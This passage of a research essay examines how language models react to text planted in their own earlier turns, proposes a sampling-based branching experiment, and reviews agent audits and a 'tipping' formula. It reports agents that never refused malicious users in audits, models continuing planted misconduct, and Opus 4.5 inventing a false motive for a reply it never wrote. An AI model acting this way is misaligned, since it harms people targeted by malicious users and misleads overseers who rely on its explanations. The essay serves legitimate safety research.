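A model counted as resisting if its final answer did not follow the planted text. To measure noticing, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the opposing texts, depending on the kind, and never mistook its own text for inserted text. It resisted 48.6% of the time after planted reasoning and about a third of the time after a planted earlier reply. Noticing and resisting often did not occur together.

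| Text planted in Claude Opus 4.5's turn | Resisted without noticing | Noticed but went along |
|---|---|---|
| Start of its reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of its reply | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier reply | 28% | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also noticed fairly often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open models Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never noticed and mostly followed the planted text.

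Models noticed planted text mainly by its style, but whether they resisted it depended mainly on whether it argued against their own preferences. When another model reworded the text without changing its position, the odds of noticing rose about fivefold in Opus 4.5 and 23-fold in Claude Haiku 4.5, but resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against a model's preference, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 6.5 to 32, depending on the model, and the odds of noticing rose by much less.

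This is partly reassuring for experiments that use planted turns. The Claude models noticed the reworded versions far more often but did not resist them more, as they should have if recognising a text as foreign weakened its influence. But Wang and colleagues found that a warning about planted text at the start of the conversation raised Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. The warning also included an instruction not to be steered by such text, which may explain as much of the increase as recognition does.

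A model can also accept a planted reply as its own and still abandon it. In one trial, the planted reply stated a preference for an open-plan workspace over a private nook. Opus 4.5 then chose the nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially," inventing a motive for a choice it had never made. For preferences like these, any pressure on the model to stay consistent with its earlier replies was often weaker than the preference itself.

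Recognition of planted turns is probably a bigger problem where trained values are at stake. When the planted turns described serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of conversations that they were not its own. This figure has no control, because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of such misconduct by Opus 4.5, and the model may disown anything bad. Either way, a planted concession about lying to a bank is more likely to arouse suspicion than one about office layouts.

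The detection figures are also probably too low. The researchers asked for an immediate answer, and Opus 4.5 did much better when it could reason first. For planted earlier replies, its accuracy, averaged over planted and genuine text, rose from near chance to around 70%. However, models rarely mentioned a replaced reply unprompted. Of 14 models asked simply to continue a conversation containing one, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

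Models' recognition of their own text could also distort the comparison with base models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognise and react to text they generated themselves. If base models do this less, the same planted turn would test different things in the two kinds of model.

### Letting chance choose the reply

One possible remedy, proposed here, is to use only words the model wrote itself. Because a model's choice of words is partly random, an experimenter can get both a concession and a refusal from the same model at the same point in a conversation.

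In the baker's case, the experimenter would stop the conversation when the baker mentions the railway station and sample, say, 60 replies. A judge that doesn't know the purpose of the test would label each reply as conceding or holding firm. The experimenter would pick one reply of each kind at random and continue both conversations with the same prepared messages about ovens and opening hours, and then the same request for the bank.

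As with the paired replies in the trees of Salmani and Lewis, chance alone decides which branch gets the concession. The model has written both replies, so it has no foreign text to recognise. Repeating this for many conversations gives the average effect of a concession:

effect = average of (Y after conceding − Y after holding firm),

where Y is 1 if the model writes the misleading paragraph and 0 if it does not.

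Suppose the experimenter runs 1,000 pairs. In 50 pairs the model writes the paragraph on both branches, in 70 only after conceding, and in 40 only after holding firm. The violation rate is 12% after conceding and 9% after holding firm, and the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 1 point. With these invented figures, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 950 pairs, or about 1,600 conversations in each version if the conversations were unrelated. Pairing reduces the number needed because both branches share whatever makes a conversation easy or hard.

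The experimenter also has to decide who writes the replies about ovens. If the model writes them, the result includes the effect of any further concessions that the first one led to. If both branches use the same prepared replies, the result includes only the direct influence of the first concession, but the experiment then contains more planted text. Running both versions would show how much of the effect passes through later replies.

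The method works only where the model could plausibly either concede or refuse. If it concedes 5% of the time, 60 samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one concession. If it concedes once in 10,000 replies, finding a concession takes far more samples, and that rare reply may be unusual in other ways. Results from borderline moments may not apply to a request that the model almost always refuses.

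Two sampled replies also differ in more than whether they concede. The conceding one may be longer or warmer, for example. Choosing pairs of similar length and tone and sampling several replies of each kind would both help.

Branching also doesn't separate authorship from content, since the conceding branch contains hopeful words that the firm branch lacks. A third branch would fix this by keeping the firm reply and having the baker's next message quote the accountant making the model's concession from the conceding branch. The first two branches would need a neutral email of the same length in that place. If the accountant's words raised the violation rate as much as the model's own, the model's authorship would have added nothing to the effect.

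### Audits and planted misconduct

Developers and auditors already test models in long interactions, but for other purposes. *ANCHOR* (July 2026) describes an automated audit of agents that work through a computer's command line. A model trained as an auditor plays a malicious user and directs products, including Claude Code and Gemini-CLI, as they take real actions in a live environment. None of the agents refused, and their scores for harm and risk ranged from 72.3 to 82.8.

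Petri, an earlier auditing tool in which a model simulates the results of the agent's actions, gave scores of only 13 to 56 and refusal rates of 20% to 79%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model did not close the gap. The score therefore depends heavily on the auditor's skill and the set-up, as well as on the agent.

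That is useful for measuring how much harm a determined user could cause. It can't show whether an agent's early cooperation made later cooperation more likely, because the auditor keeps pressuring the agent throughout. An auditor could begin to test this by copying a session halfway through, replacing the agent's earlier replies in one copy, and giving both copies the same next request.

Developers also test models with planted replies. Wang and colleagues cite evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic among those that use planted text, and describe tests of whether a model continues misconduct that has been planted in its own earlier turns. These tests are close to the own-words version, but the rate at which a model continues the misconduct is hard to interpret by itself. A low rate may mean that the model resists its own bad record or that it recognised the record as someone else's. A high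 rate may mean that it would have behaved just as badly in a fresh conversation, or after reading about another agent's misconduct. Measuring misconduct in those two conditions as well would test why the model continues.

### A formula for when a conversation tips

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) gives a formula for predicting when a model's output will turn from good to bad. Johnson and Huo, physicists at George Washington University, first posted the paper as a preprint. The journal *Patterns* has since published it, according to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026).

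The formula uses three lists of numbers from inside the model. C is the average internal state over the conversation so far. B is the average state for six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The product C·D, calculated in the same way as a position on the Assistant Axis, is larger when the two states point in similar directions. If C·D is greater than C·B, the formula predicts undesirable text at once. Otherwise, the model begins with desirable text and turns after about

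n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

steps, provided that B·D is greater than B·B. If B·D is smaller, it never turns.

With invented values of C·B = 2, C·D = 1, B·B = 1 and B·D = 1.5, the first fraction is −1 / −0.5 = 2 and the exponential is e¹, or about 2.7. Their product is about 5.4, so the formula predicts a turn at the sixth step. The model turns because desirable text overlaps more with D than with B in this example, so each good sentence brings it closer to a bad one. Self-consistency pressure should do the opposite and protect a model whose earlier words are good.

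Johnson and Huo tested the forecast much more narrowly than their paper's title suggests. They used seven base models, from GPT-2 to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula predicted only whether undesirable text would come immediately or later, and it was right in 19 of 21 cases. It also made each prediction after the model had produced the first token of its answer.

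The researchers compare the formula's accuracy with a coin toss, which is too easy a standard. In their earlier preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but someone who always predicted an immediate turn would have been right in 13. A method with a 13-in-18 chance of success on each case would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time. The formula may well do better than the simple rule, but 18 cases are too few to establish that.

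The researchers did not calculate n* for commercial chatbots, since doing so requires access to a model's internal state. Instead, they argue that patterns in other people's safety tests resemble what the formula predicts. They also argue that alignment training changes the competition between good and bad text without removing it, but they did not compare forecasts for a base model and its post-trained version.

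They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from 19 people's conversations, which Moore and colleagues had collected. A reply was more likely to be harmful when a larger share of the earlier content was harmful (odds ratio 4.7) or when the user's message just before it was harmful (odds ratio 2.7). Conversation length had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.04). In the replays by Moore, Mock and colleagues, however, GPT-5.4 did worse with more messages even when the share of bad replies was the same.

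Johnson and Huo conclude that only an account like theirs predicts this ordering. But an odds ratio depends on the units of its predictor, so the ratios for a share, a single message and length can't be ranked without a common scale. The analysis used message labels, not the models' internal states, so it does not test the formula directly. Self-consistency pressure, pattern imitation and a user who keeps returning to the same delusion would all make harmful replies cluster. The clustering was also weak, with a correlation of 0.09 between one reply and the next, though it was far too consistent to be chance.

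The main limitation of C as a measure of self-consistency pressure is that it averages over every token in the conversation, with no separate term for the speaker. The formula would give different forecasts for the accountant's emails and the model's own concessions only if the model's internal states already differed between them, which the researchers did not test.
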